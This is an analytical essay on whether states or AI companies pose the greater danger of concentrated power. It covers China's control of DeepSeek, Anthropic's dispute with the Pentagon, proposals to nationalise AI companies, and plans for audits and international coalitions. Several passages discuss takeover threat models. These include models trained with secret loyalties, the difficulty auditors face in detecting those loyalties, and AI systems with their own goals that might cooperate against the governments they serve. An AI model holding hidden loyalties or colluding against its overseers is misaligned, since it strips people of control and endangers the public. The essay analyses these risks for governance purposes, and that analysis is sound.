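The Chinese government has more direct control over how companies train their models. It tells them which restrictions to add, whereas the Pentagon tried to remove restrictions that an American company had chosen for itself. Rules from 2023 require the output of AI systems that generate text or images to reflect "core socialist values". *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek complies by making its models censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of the Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan. Government services use the models, as do surveillance systems that report to the security services and the armed forces.

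The Party has also spent a decade on military-civil fusion, its policy of moving useful technology quickly from private companies to the armed forces. Segal thinks the Party's stable relationship with companies gives China an advantage over the United States, where the government and the country's best AI companies argue in court.

A Chinese company that quarrels with the state has little protection. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology group Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing to date, that of his finance company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. By contrast, Anthropic criticised its government in the United States, won a court order within a month of the ban, and listed its shares that same year.

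Even so, the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap, as Segal acknowledges. A company that wants to build the best model as soon as possible has a reason to buy American chips, while state media and officials celebrate DeepSeek as proof that China can become self-sufficient in AI. A company may also publish its model's weights to attract users and developers abroad, which puts copies downloaded there beyond the Party's control. The Party can punish executives at any time, but like any government, it still needs people with enough expertise to understand what a company's newest models can do.

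### How states and companies strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel think it is a mistake to treat the relationship between governments and AI companies as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as accounts of it often do. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other side does, and distinguish four patterns by which side acts and whether the other becomes stronger or weaker.

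| Who acts | Effect on the other side | Singh and Reuel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Weakens the state | Meta's social networks spread Russian disinformation in the United States and helped Russians to get round their own government's control of the news |
| State | Weakens companies | The European Union can fine the largest online platforms up to 6 percent of their annual turnover for breaking its rules |
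| Company | Strengthens the state | DeepSeek's models help the Chinese government with censorship and surveillance |
| State | Strengthens companies | The Trump administration removed rules on AI and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres |

The same two parties can fit several of these patterns at once. The Pentagon and Anthropic strengthened each other when the Pentagon gave the company a security clearance and a contract, and Anthropic supplied Claude. The Pentagon then weakened Anthropic by excluding it, and Anthropic limited the Pentagon's power by suing it. Meanwhile, other agencies were learning to use Mythos.

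The danger from states and the danger from companies can grow together. A government that helps its AI companies build faster gains better tools for war and surveillance, and the companies gain money, influence and a customer that depends on them. Foreign governments or ordinary citizens, who have no role in either the government or the companies, may lose power as a result.

The framework is better at sorting examples than at predicting outcomes. Singh and Reuel offer no way to measure power, so they can't show which side is gaining overall. They also find it hard to say whether a company such as Meta means to weaken a state or merely fails to stop others from using its services to do so. They point out that the framework captures only first effects. A company that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but the government may later be unable to rule without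 the company's technology.

Company leaders can also gain influence by joining the government's work. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a review of the technologies and weapons the American military will need. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, the project's leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. They work under Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says participants gain no advantage in winning contracts.

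Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the project breaks a law requiring open meetings, public records and balanced membership. In November, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records and described the project's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public". Until those records are open, outsiders cannot tell how much Musk and Luckey influence what the Pentagon buys from companies like their own.

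## Which danger is greater: the competing judgements

People who disagree about whether states or companies pose the greater danger often mean different things by "greater". Some mean more likely, while others mean more harmful or harder to undo. Where they live also matters, because American AI may affect Canadians as much as Americans, but only Americans can vote against the president.

### Criteria for comparing the dangers

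Which danger is greater depends on at least five things: how likely each one is, how much harm it would do, who would suffer that harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether anyone could hold the people behind it accountable. The comparison should also include a government's use of AI against its own people, because it differs from foreign domination on all five.

| | A state dominates its rivals | A government uses AI against its own people | A company overpowers its government |
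|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Low while nuclear deterrence holds | High, since it requires no lead over anyone | Low while several companies have similar models |
| Scale of harm | Possibly the whole world | One country at a time | One country, or the world if that country is a great power |
| Who could hold it to account | The dominant state's own voters, if it is a democracy | Courts, voters and officials, while they stay independent | Police, courts and regulators, while the state can do without the company |
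| Reversibility | Rivals might catch up, unless the leader stops them | Poor once machines replace soldiers and police | Good at first, poor once the state depends on the company |
| Who is exposed | Mainly foreigners | The government's own people | The company's home country first |

The usual reason for trusting a democratic government more than a company is weaker for people outside the United States, who elect neither the president nor Anthropic's board. The president also commands an army. A company that can refuse a military order might protect people in other countries, although it could also cut off their countries' access to its models.

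A less likely danger can still be the more important one. In a toy example with invented numbers, a repressive regime does 10 units of harm a year, whether a state or a company runs it.

| Toy case | Chance | Harm per year | Years it lasts | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regime that people eventually overthrow | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0.20 × 10 × 10 = 20 |
| A regime that nobody can overthrow | 4% | 10 | 200 | 0.04 × 10 × 200 = 80 |

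The longer-lasting regime is one-fifth as likely, but its expected harm is four times as large, so it is the greater danger unless its probability is below 1 percent. This result depends mostly on the guess that the regime would last 200 years, and nobody has evidence of how long one that relied on AI would last. Two people who agree about everything happening today could therefore disagree about which danger is greater.

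### Whether a company could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (26 January 2026) compares companies and governments more directly than most writing on the subject. It is a short note on what would happen if the first project to build AGI became the de facto world government.

The most obvious way to settle whom an AGI obeys is to give the project's board the final say. The board would then control both the AGI and the systems the AGI built. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project could have a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly checked it. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm every army without bloodshed, or claim the resources of space. The project could give up this power, for example by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could force it to. This assumes that people can control the AI, and that progress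 is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one place.

According to the note, a private company is less likely to reach this position than a project led by one or more governments. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. No authority has the same power over a government, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips.

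The point about hard power is sound, but the point about monitoring is weaker, because the American government still relies largely on companies to tell it what their unreleased models can do.

Even if the note is right, most of the overall risk could still come from companies, because they are the ones now building the leading models. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a company builds the first AGI and a 10 percent chance that a government does. If a company would then have a 2 percent chance of becoming a world government, and a government project a 10 percent chance, the overall risks are:

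- from a company: 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8 percent
- from a government project: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent

The note also predicts that the government will intervene if a company develops AGI first. Some cases that begin with a company would then end with a government in control of the seized AGI, facing few of the checks that had restrained the company.

Forethought argues that a company is the least likely to become a world government, but still treats the possibility as a reason to want a government to lead the first AGI project. Corporate governance was not designed to handle political power, and Forethought calls it untested in that role. A company's AGI might obey the chief executive, which would probably mean autocracy. If it obeyed the company's formal rules instead, the chief executive might outwit the board, win it over or start ignoring it. Even if everyone followed the rules, ultimate power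 would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Democratic government is the best way yet tried of handling political power, and people have more reason to accept its authority.

Corporate rule has some precedent. The East India Company governed Bengal, and its conduct during the famine there supports the note's view that companies make poor rulers. The claim about governments is less well supported. A state project would not be democratic just because voters had chosen the president, and the coups report warns that the official in charge of the project could try to seize power.

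A bigger problem is that the note's two claims favor opposite choices. If government projects are more likely to become world governments, choosing one makes a world government more likely, even if it also makes that outcome less bad. Suppose a world government run by a company would do 100 units of harm and one run by a democratic state would do 40. With the same chances as before, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for a company project and 0.10 × 40 = 4 for a government project. The government project would be the better choice only if its rule did less than a fifth as much harm as the company's.

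The note's case is much stronger if government intervention is almost certain, because the choice is then between a government project that officials have planned and one they improvise in an emergency. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman has long thought it "might be better" for a government to build AGI, though he did not consider this likely on the current path.

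Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly and describes the note as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications. It argues only that the prospect of a world government makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that such a project would be best overall.

The number of AI projects matters, as well as who runs them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging all Western work into one project would probably do more harm than good. The merger would leave no rival developers with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing such as secret loyalties. Other people would get less access to advanced AI, because the project would not have to compete for customers. Its designers could add checks and balances, but a later government could remove them more easily than a company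 could escape its competitors.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* also suggests that several projects could relieve much of the concern, and that if there is only one, nothing matters more than the institution governing it. A government could run several projects itself. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. But both laboratories answered to the same president, so this kind of competition protects against poor work better than against abuse of power.

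### Amodei's order of concern

Dario Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the same day as the Forethought note. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists the actors who might use AI to seize or extend power, "in order of severity":

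1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs.
2. **Democracies with competitive AI.** They need AI to defend themselves, but it takes so few people to operate that leaders could get around the safeguards that stop armies and spy agencies from turning on citizens.
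3. **Other non-democratic countries with large data centres.** Most can't develop leading models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run models there.
4. **AI companies.** They have the models, the data centres and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei says he looked for actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression. Leading AI companies score very high on access and much lower on the other two. His ranking therefore assumes that an army and legal authority matter more than having the best models. That assumption is reasonable while a government can shut a company down, but it would be wrong in the situation Cotra describes, where the leading company's AI is the only thing that can defend against that same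 AI.

The third and fourth places are the hardest to justify. A country that seized a data centre could run only the models it could obtain, which might be out of date within months, while a leading company could keep improving its own. Amodei does say he worries much less about such countries than about China.

His list also covers only power gained through force, surveillance or manipulation. Elsewhere in the essay he worries that a few rich people could control government policy through wealth alone, especially if the economy no longer needed most people's work. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of American output in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. A list that included this kind of influence might rank AI companies and their owners higher, because they could acquire it legally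 and without defeating anyone.

Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Amodei has an obvious interest in seeing China as the main threat and companies as the least of the four. But he also invites more scrutiny of his own company, and his claims about Chinese surveillance do not depend on his word. His motives give more reason to doubt his ranking than to doubt that these dangers exist.

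By June 2026, after his company's clash with the Pentagon, Amodei was putting more emphasis on dividing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he trusted neither governments nor companies with full control of AI and wanted checks on both. He did not withdraw his earlier ranking, and he still wanted democracies to lead. The two essays are consistent, since companies can be dangerous even if governments are more so.

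Amodei's June position requires governments and companies to stay strong and independent enough to restrain each other. A company far ahead of its competitors might escape the government's control, and if the government absorbed the companies, they would no longer act as a check on it. The two sides could also find it more profitable to cooperate than to restrain each other. In January, Amodei was already concerned that technology companies were reluctant to criticise the American government while the government opposed regulating AI.

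### Whether an autocratic state is an aggressive one

Amodei puts China first partly because its government is autocratic. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, not whether it threatens others. The magazine would judge whether other countries should fear a state's AI by how aggressive that state is. It considers the American record far worse than China's, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland. It also notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's use of AI.

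Amodei's essay contains three possible replies. First, AI could make repression last by replacing the people who carry it out and sometimes refuse orders. He later called such repression "potentially permanent". Second, repression could spread, because China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Several AI powers might keep each other in check, like the three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while the people in each had no way to resist. Third, a state might take over other countries with surveillance and propaganda alone, perhaps leaving no clear moment of attack at which a nuclear response would make sense.

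The points about repression lasting and spreading are good reasons to fear an AI-backed autocracy even if it never invades anyone. They don't show that it would threaten Americans, so they count against the magazine's view only if harm to a state's own people matters as much as harm to foreigners. The point about propaganda does concern foreigners, but it applies to any state with the best AI, including the United States.

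A state's past behaviour is also an uncertain guide to what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage. China has never had the military reach that the United States has had since 1945, so its shorter record of foreign wars may partly reflect fewer opportunities. Political scientists have long observed that democracies seldom fight each other, though they often fight other kinds of state. This pattern is more reassuring for a democracy such as Canada than for Iran or Venezuela. On balance, the objection refutes the claim that Chinese leadership in AI must be worse for every other country. It does not show that the two governments are equally dangerous to their own citizens, because Americans can vote out a president while Chinese citizens cannot remove the Party.

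### The case against nationalisation

People weigh the same two dangers when they argue over nationalising AI companies. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that a public fund would hold. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) says the plan would give the government votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asks whether a handful of billionaires should determine humanity's future with almost no democratic input.

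The extra powers matter more than the shares. Half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would carry only about 25 percent of the votes on most matters, because the founders hold a special share. The right to block decisions would give officials much more influence over what the company built.

Adam Thierer argues against full state ownership and partial stakes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks officials would choose which companies and technical methods to support, companies would compete for political favour instead of customers, and the United States would lose the private investment behind its lead in AI. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American air fares and routes. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Jimmy Carter chose to help fix the board, concluded that the industry had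 captured it so completely that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers.

Most of these arguments concern efficiency, but the one most directly related to power concerns speech. Thierer fears that a government with a stake in AI companies would press them to change their models' answers. He notes that the Trump administration has already used its special rights over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters over coverage he disliked. A government that could put similar pressure on the companies behind a few widely used AI models would influence far more of what people read.

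Thierer sees many competing models as the best safeguard against concentrated power, so his case depends on competition lasting. Many models do compete in late 2026, but that would change if automated research put one company far ahead. Private ownership would then leave power in a few hands, which is what he wants to prevent.

Reason cites Facebook's history as grounds to doubt that any company's lead will last. In the 2010s, many people thought Facebook was so dominant that only the government could loosen its hold, but then teenagers left for other services. The comparison is a useful warning against treating today's leaders as permanent, but an AI company might be able to use its product to invent a better one, which Facebook could not do.

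### The case for nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, the journalist Ackerman (2026) makes the opposite argument. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks it shouldn't be left to a few very rich men. As evidence, he cites the industry's own statements, such as the estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is more than 10 percent. Because outsiders can't see inside the companies, Ackerman thinks they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to inflate share prices.

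Some of his evidence is weaker. He attacks a draft law backed by Anthropic under which, he says, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He presents this as permission to cause any smaller harm, but a threshold for keeping a model off the market does not by itself permit harms below it.

Ackerman had set out a legal route a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He argues that if the AI industry is vital to national security, as its executives say, it is too important for a few owners to control, and only the state is strong enough to take it from them. He would use the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. If the companies ran out of money and asked for a bailout, the government could insist on prices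 "just pennies shy of confiscatory" or put them into receivership.

Ackerman acknowledges the legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, and a year later Congress declined to renew the part of the Defense Production Act that let presidents requisition property. Ackerman accepts that the act might not allow outright nationalisation, but hopes creative lawyers could get close. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, finds the law ambiguous in ways that could help either side, depending on what the government demands.

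In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman added that the owners should get nothing, because he regards the matter as a "sovereignty question". Taking the companies without payment would be harder still, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason (2026), argues that even Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' shares would violate the amendment. Paying the market price for both Anthropic and OpenAI would cost more than $2.8 trillion at their 2026 valuations, nearly four times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest that year.

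Ackerman's argument works only if the government would use the companies for the public's benefit. He imagines a revived American left in charge, but the powers he wants the government to use belong to whoever is president. In late 2026 that is Donald Trump, whose administration tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ackerman objects to the companies partly because they are becoming part of the security state, and nationalisation under the wrong president would complete that process.

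In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose a more limited version. They would nationalise the two companies only if investors gave up on them. Public laboratories would then develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water and electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Anthropic's successful share listing makes such a loss of investor support look unlikely for now. The plan also relies on Congress to supervise the laboratories well, though that supervision would at least be outside the president's direct control.

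Some socialists reject nationalisation too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI exists to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing its owner would not alter this. The argument is plausible for jobs, since a state-owned model could replace a clerk as easily as a private one. It is much less convincing for coups, because whoever controls an AI system's training can decide whose orders it follows.

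## Proposals for limiting both state and company power

Nationalisation would move control of AI from companies to the government but keep it concentrated. Most other proposals try to divide control, but many weaken one side by strengthening the other, so a rule that makes a company coup harder can make it easier for a government to abuse its power.

### Rules for companies

Cotra, who fears that one company could become stronger than its government, suggests two rules. One would require a company to sell any model it uses internally to any buyer. The police, rival developers and foreign governments could then use the same model to defend themselves.

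The drawback of Cotra's rule is that criminals could buy the models too. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Cotra's rule would make a company either sell such a model or stop using it. A company might also sell a heavily restricted version and keep an unrestricted one, so the rule would have to define what counts as the same model. Even then, a company with more chips could run far more copies than its customers could.

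Forethought proposes a milder version, in which the leading developer must sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation counts both the chips' work and improvements in the algorithms. Competitors would never be more than a year behind if the leader's effective computation grew tenfold a year, or more than a month behind if it grew tenfold a month. The rule would therefore limit the gap in capability even during an intelligence explosion. But more companies would hold powerful weights, so thieves would have more places to steal them from.

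Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train them differently. This would protect against a company's leaders, but much less against a government that makes the laws or interprets them to suit itself. A model that refused only illegal orders would still assist with the lawful mass surveillance that Amodei objected to in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

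### Audits and multiple suppliers

Cotra notes that a third party would have to check whether companies followed either rule. Testing a finished model is a weak way to look for a secret loyalty, because the loyalty might show only in a crisis. Auditors would also need to see the training data, the instructions given to the AI systems that do the training, and the records of who changed them.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside "embedded evaluators" the same access as its employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model. He mainly wanted them to check that companies follow their own safety practices, but inspectors looking for hidden loyalties in a model would need the same access.

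The evaluators would have to be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, alleges that the organisations likely to do this work depend on Anthropic and its associates for money and personal connections. The column relies heavily on insinuation, but the problem is real, because few people outside the industry know enough to inspect a leading AI company. A framework Anthropic published in June would require evaluators with no financial ties to the company. Evaluators would also be rated and assigned to companies, so that a company could not pick the most lenient one, The Decoder reports. But whoever assigns the evaluators would have power over the companies, and a president who wanted loyal AI could assign evaluators who would overlook that loyalty.

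A government can also protect itself by buying AI from several companies. Suppose each supplier's models have an independent 5 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty. If an army relies on one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that all of its AI is disloyal. With three suppliers, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000 (0.05³), but the chance that at least one of them is disloyal rises to 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). Davidson has warned that a disloyal minority could be enough if the other systems did nothing. Buying from several suppliers therefore works best if the government also prepares each system to resist the others.

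The chances of different AI systems turning against their users might not be independent. Cotra points out that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways. If this training gave the systems goals of their own, even the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments.

### Limits on the government's own use of AI

None of these measures does much to stop a president from abusing AI. Amodei proposed four that would in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*:

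- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers as well as to their commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, including for law enforcement.
- American agencies should lose the ability to buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, which current law allows.
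- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government is using against them.

The ban on domestic use is the easiest to defend, because it would not weaken a country against foreign armies. An off switch is harder to get right. If it is slow, the country could lose a battle, and if it is connected to a network, an enemy might hack it. A president willing to defy a court might also order engineers to remove the switch, so someone outside the president's command would have to control both the switch and the AI's training.

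Equal access to AI would help people defend themselves if a leader used cheap AI labour to prosecute opponents for minor offences. Equal access would be hard to guarantee if the government used classified models. All four measures also require legislators to limit powers that their own party may hold, and a government that still obeys the courts.

### Why equal competitors have less time for safety

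Several equally capable companies can check one another, but Cotra warns that a tight race leaves less time for work on keeping AI under human control. Deliberately keeping the companies equally capable would also be hard.

In November 2026, Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. If capability doubles every six months, a six-week delay puts a company behind by a factor of about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the factor is about 2.6. Companies would therefore be under the most pressure to skip safety work during an intelligence explosion, when they would need it most.

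Competition can also help safety. Forethought notes that companies have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products, as long as customers can tell which products are safer. The government could also ease competitive pressure by requiring every company to do the same safety work. This would keep the benefits of having several companies, but it would need a regulator who could verify that work.

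### One Western project or several

Merging the Western companies' work into a single AGI project would end the race between them, though teams within the project might still compete. According to Forethought's analysis, the effect on the race with China is much less clear. The project could pool all the West's chips, which might give it a longer lead and more time to stop for safety checks. But it could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own projects in response or try to slow the Western one, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing would be politically harder.

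Merging the companies' work into a single project might improve security, because there would be fewer separate systems to protect and more help from the government. But the project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. A large enough project might also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

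The clearest drawback of a merger is that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rivals to expose a secret loyalty. It would also be closer to the president, who could give it attention he would otherwise have to divide among several companies. Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it has not seen a plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once the project was powerful enough.

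This judgement depends on how Forethought ranks the dangers. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals at less than 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to end the domestic race. Forethought also assumes that the government could regulate several companies well enough to stop them from neglecting safety, but American law does not yet do so.

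Forethought disputes the view that training will become too expensive for more than one project, making a merger inevitable. It argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each cover their costs with half of the revenue. It thinks the number of projects matters less than how they are designed. A single project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies might need permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. Both arrangements would keep some competition, but whoever ran the project or granted permission would still have great power.

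### A project shared by several countries

A project run by several governments would make it harder for any one leader to take control. Forethought's note on world government recommends a coalition of democracies, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty for such a project.

The note proposes a temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The governments behind Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, did this. The reason for making it temporary is that nobody knows how to design a good world government for a future with superintelligence, and people might do it better later with AI's help. The risk is that whoever controlled the project when the term ended would have a superintelligence and little reason to renegotiate,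 so a temporary term is safe only if no member can take over before it ends.

Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If every country had one vote instead, a citizen of a country of 3.4 million people would have about 100 times as much influence as a citizen of the United States, which has about 340 million. If each person had a vote, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Fixed shares that roughly reflect population prevent both problems, but they become less fair as populations change.

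Voting shares would matter little if one member had all the equipment. If the project's data centres were in the United States, an American president could seize them whatever the treaty said. The other members would need some of the data centres, control over essential parts of the chip supply, or a way to disable the system from abroad. The note mentions that a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, but concludes that such a coalition would be more likely than a single country to become a world government, because few outsiders could restrain it.

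Forethought gives three reasons for leaving out undemocratic countries. First, the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a worldwide body. Second, in a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Third, going from one ruler to representing 100 million people multiplies representation by 100 million, while going from a few hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. That way of counting makes the exclusion of most of humanity look minor, and people in the excluded countries are unlikely to accept it.

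The note recognises that excluded countries might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the project. It therefore proposes giving them large benefits from AGI and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. The benefits are the easier part, because the project could start delivering them early. The promises are harder because, as Patell and Guest describe, a project with a decisive strategic advantage could later break them. Excluded countries would have more reason to believe the promises if they could inspect the project or held something it needed, such as chipmaking materials.

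### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, and defend each other with AI-assisted weapons, cyber defences and intelligence, but they would not build AGI jointly. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. Each would remain fully sovereign, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

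The coalition's members would deny China advanced chips, which would make it harder for China to dominate other countries. The coalition would do less to protect its smaller members from the United States, where the companies with the best models are based. Those members would have no vote on how Anthropic or OpenAI trained a model, and American officials could still order a company to stop supplying them.

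An excluded government could easily see the plan as a bid for dominance. Amodei wants to make staying out less and less attractive, and expects the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" governments that remain committed to repression. The Decoder compared his June plan to a Cold War playbook. China's state-run *Global Times* used the same phrase about his September essay, according to Hot Air, and a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Such statements don't show what China's leaders privately believe, but it would be reasonable for those leaders to fear the plan if they thought superintelligence was close. Under the proposal in Forethought's note, outsiders would get benefits and security even if they never joined, so they would have less reason to sabotage the project.

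In the last step of Amodei's September plan, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This conflicts with the chip controls he also supports, which protect the democracies' lead but make it harder to convince China that the lead is no threat. The controls might still give China a reason to negotiate, but only if the democracies were willing to relax them in return for limits that both sides could verify.

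### The November 2026 proposals to slow AI development

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for American legislation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. Both plans are mainly meant to keep AI under human control and prevent its misuse. They also affect the balance of power between states and companies, because a rule on what a company may train covers models it uses only internally, which a sales ban does not.

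Amodei's law would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as testing and embedded evaluators. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Safety work would probably be exempt. Anthropic currently waits 14 days. If training took no time and each model were twice as capable as the last, a 90-day wait would allow about four doublings a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. At four doublings a year, a company three months ahead of a rival would have a model at most about twice as capable. But the wait does not limit how much better each model can be than the last, so Amodei also wants an agency to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

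OpenAI's plan began with a proposal on 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limit would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

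perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and if it is always one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would let the limits rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

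| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who would set the limits | A federal agency, under a law passed by Congress | Developers, through shared standards, with society deciding how far AI may surpass people |
| What they would measure | Capabilities and safeguards | Perplexity and other tests, then how well people can monitor the model |
| Who would verify compliance | Government agencies, or private bodies they license | Not settled |
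| Who would enforce the limits | The government, by blocking training or release | Not settled |

Neither company has a finished measure. Amodei concedes that the capability tests his thresholds need are still in development. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce the thresholds until the tests exist. Perplexity can already be measured, but Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company could also use a model with an acceptable score in dangerous ways.

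Enforcement is the larger difference. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Shared limits would reduce this disadvantage only if OpenAI could trust the others to obey them. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The voluntary White House Accord does not solve this problem, and Congress had passed no new law when VandeHei and Allen wrote, 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay.

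A law letting the government block AI models would also give it great power over the companies that make them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this objection serious, since an administration could withhold permission to train until a company dropped limits that officials disliked. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model only for specific dangers, with protections against political favouritism. His November plan would let an agency block a model that posed no immediate danger, so it would need stronger protections.

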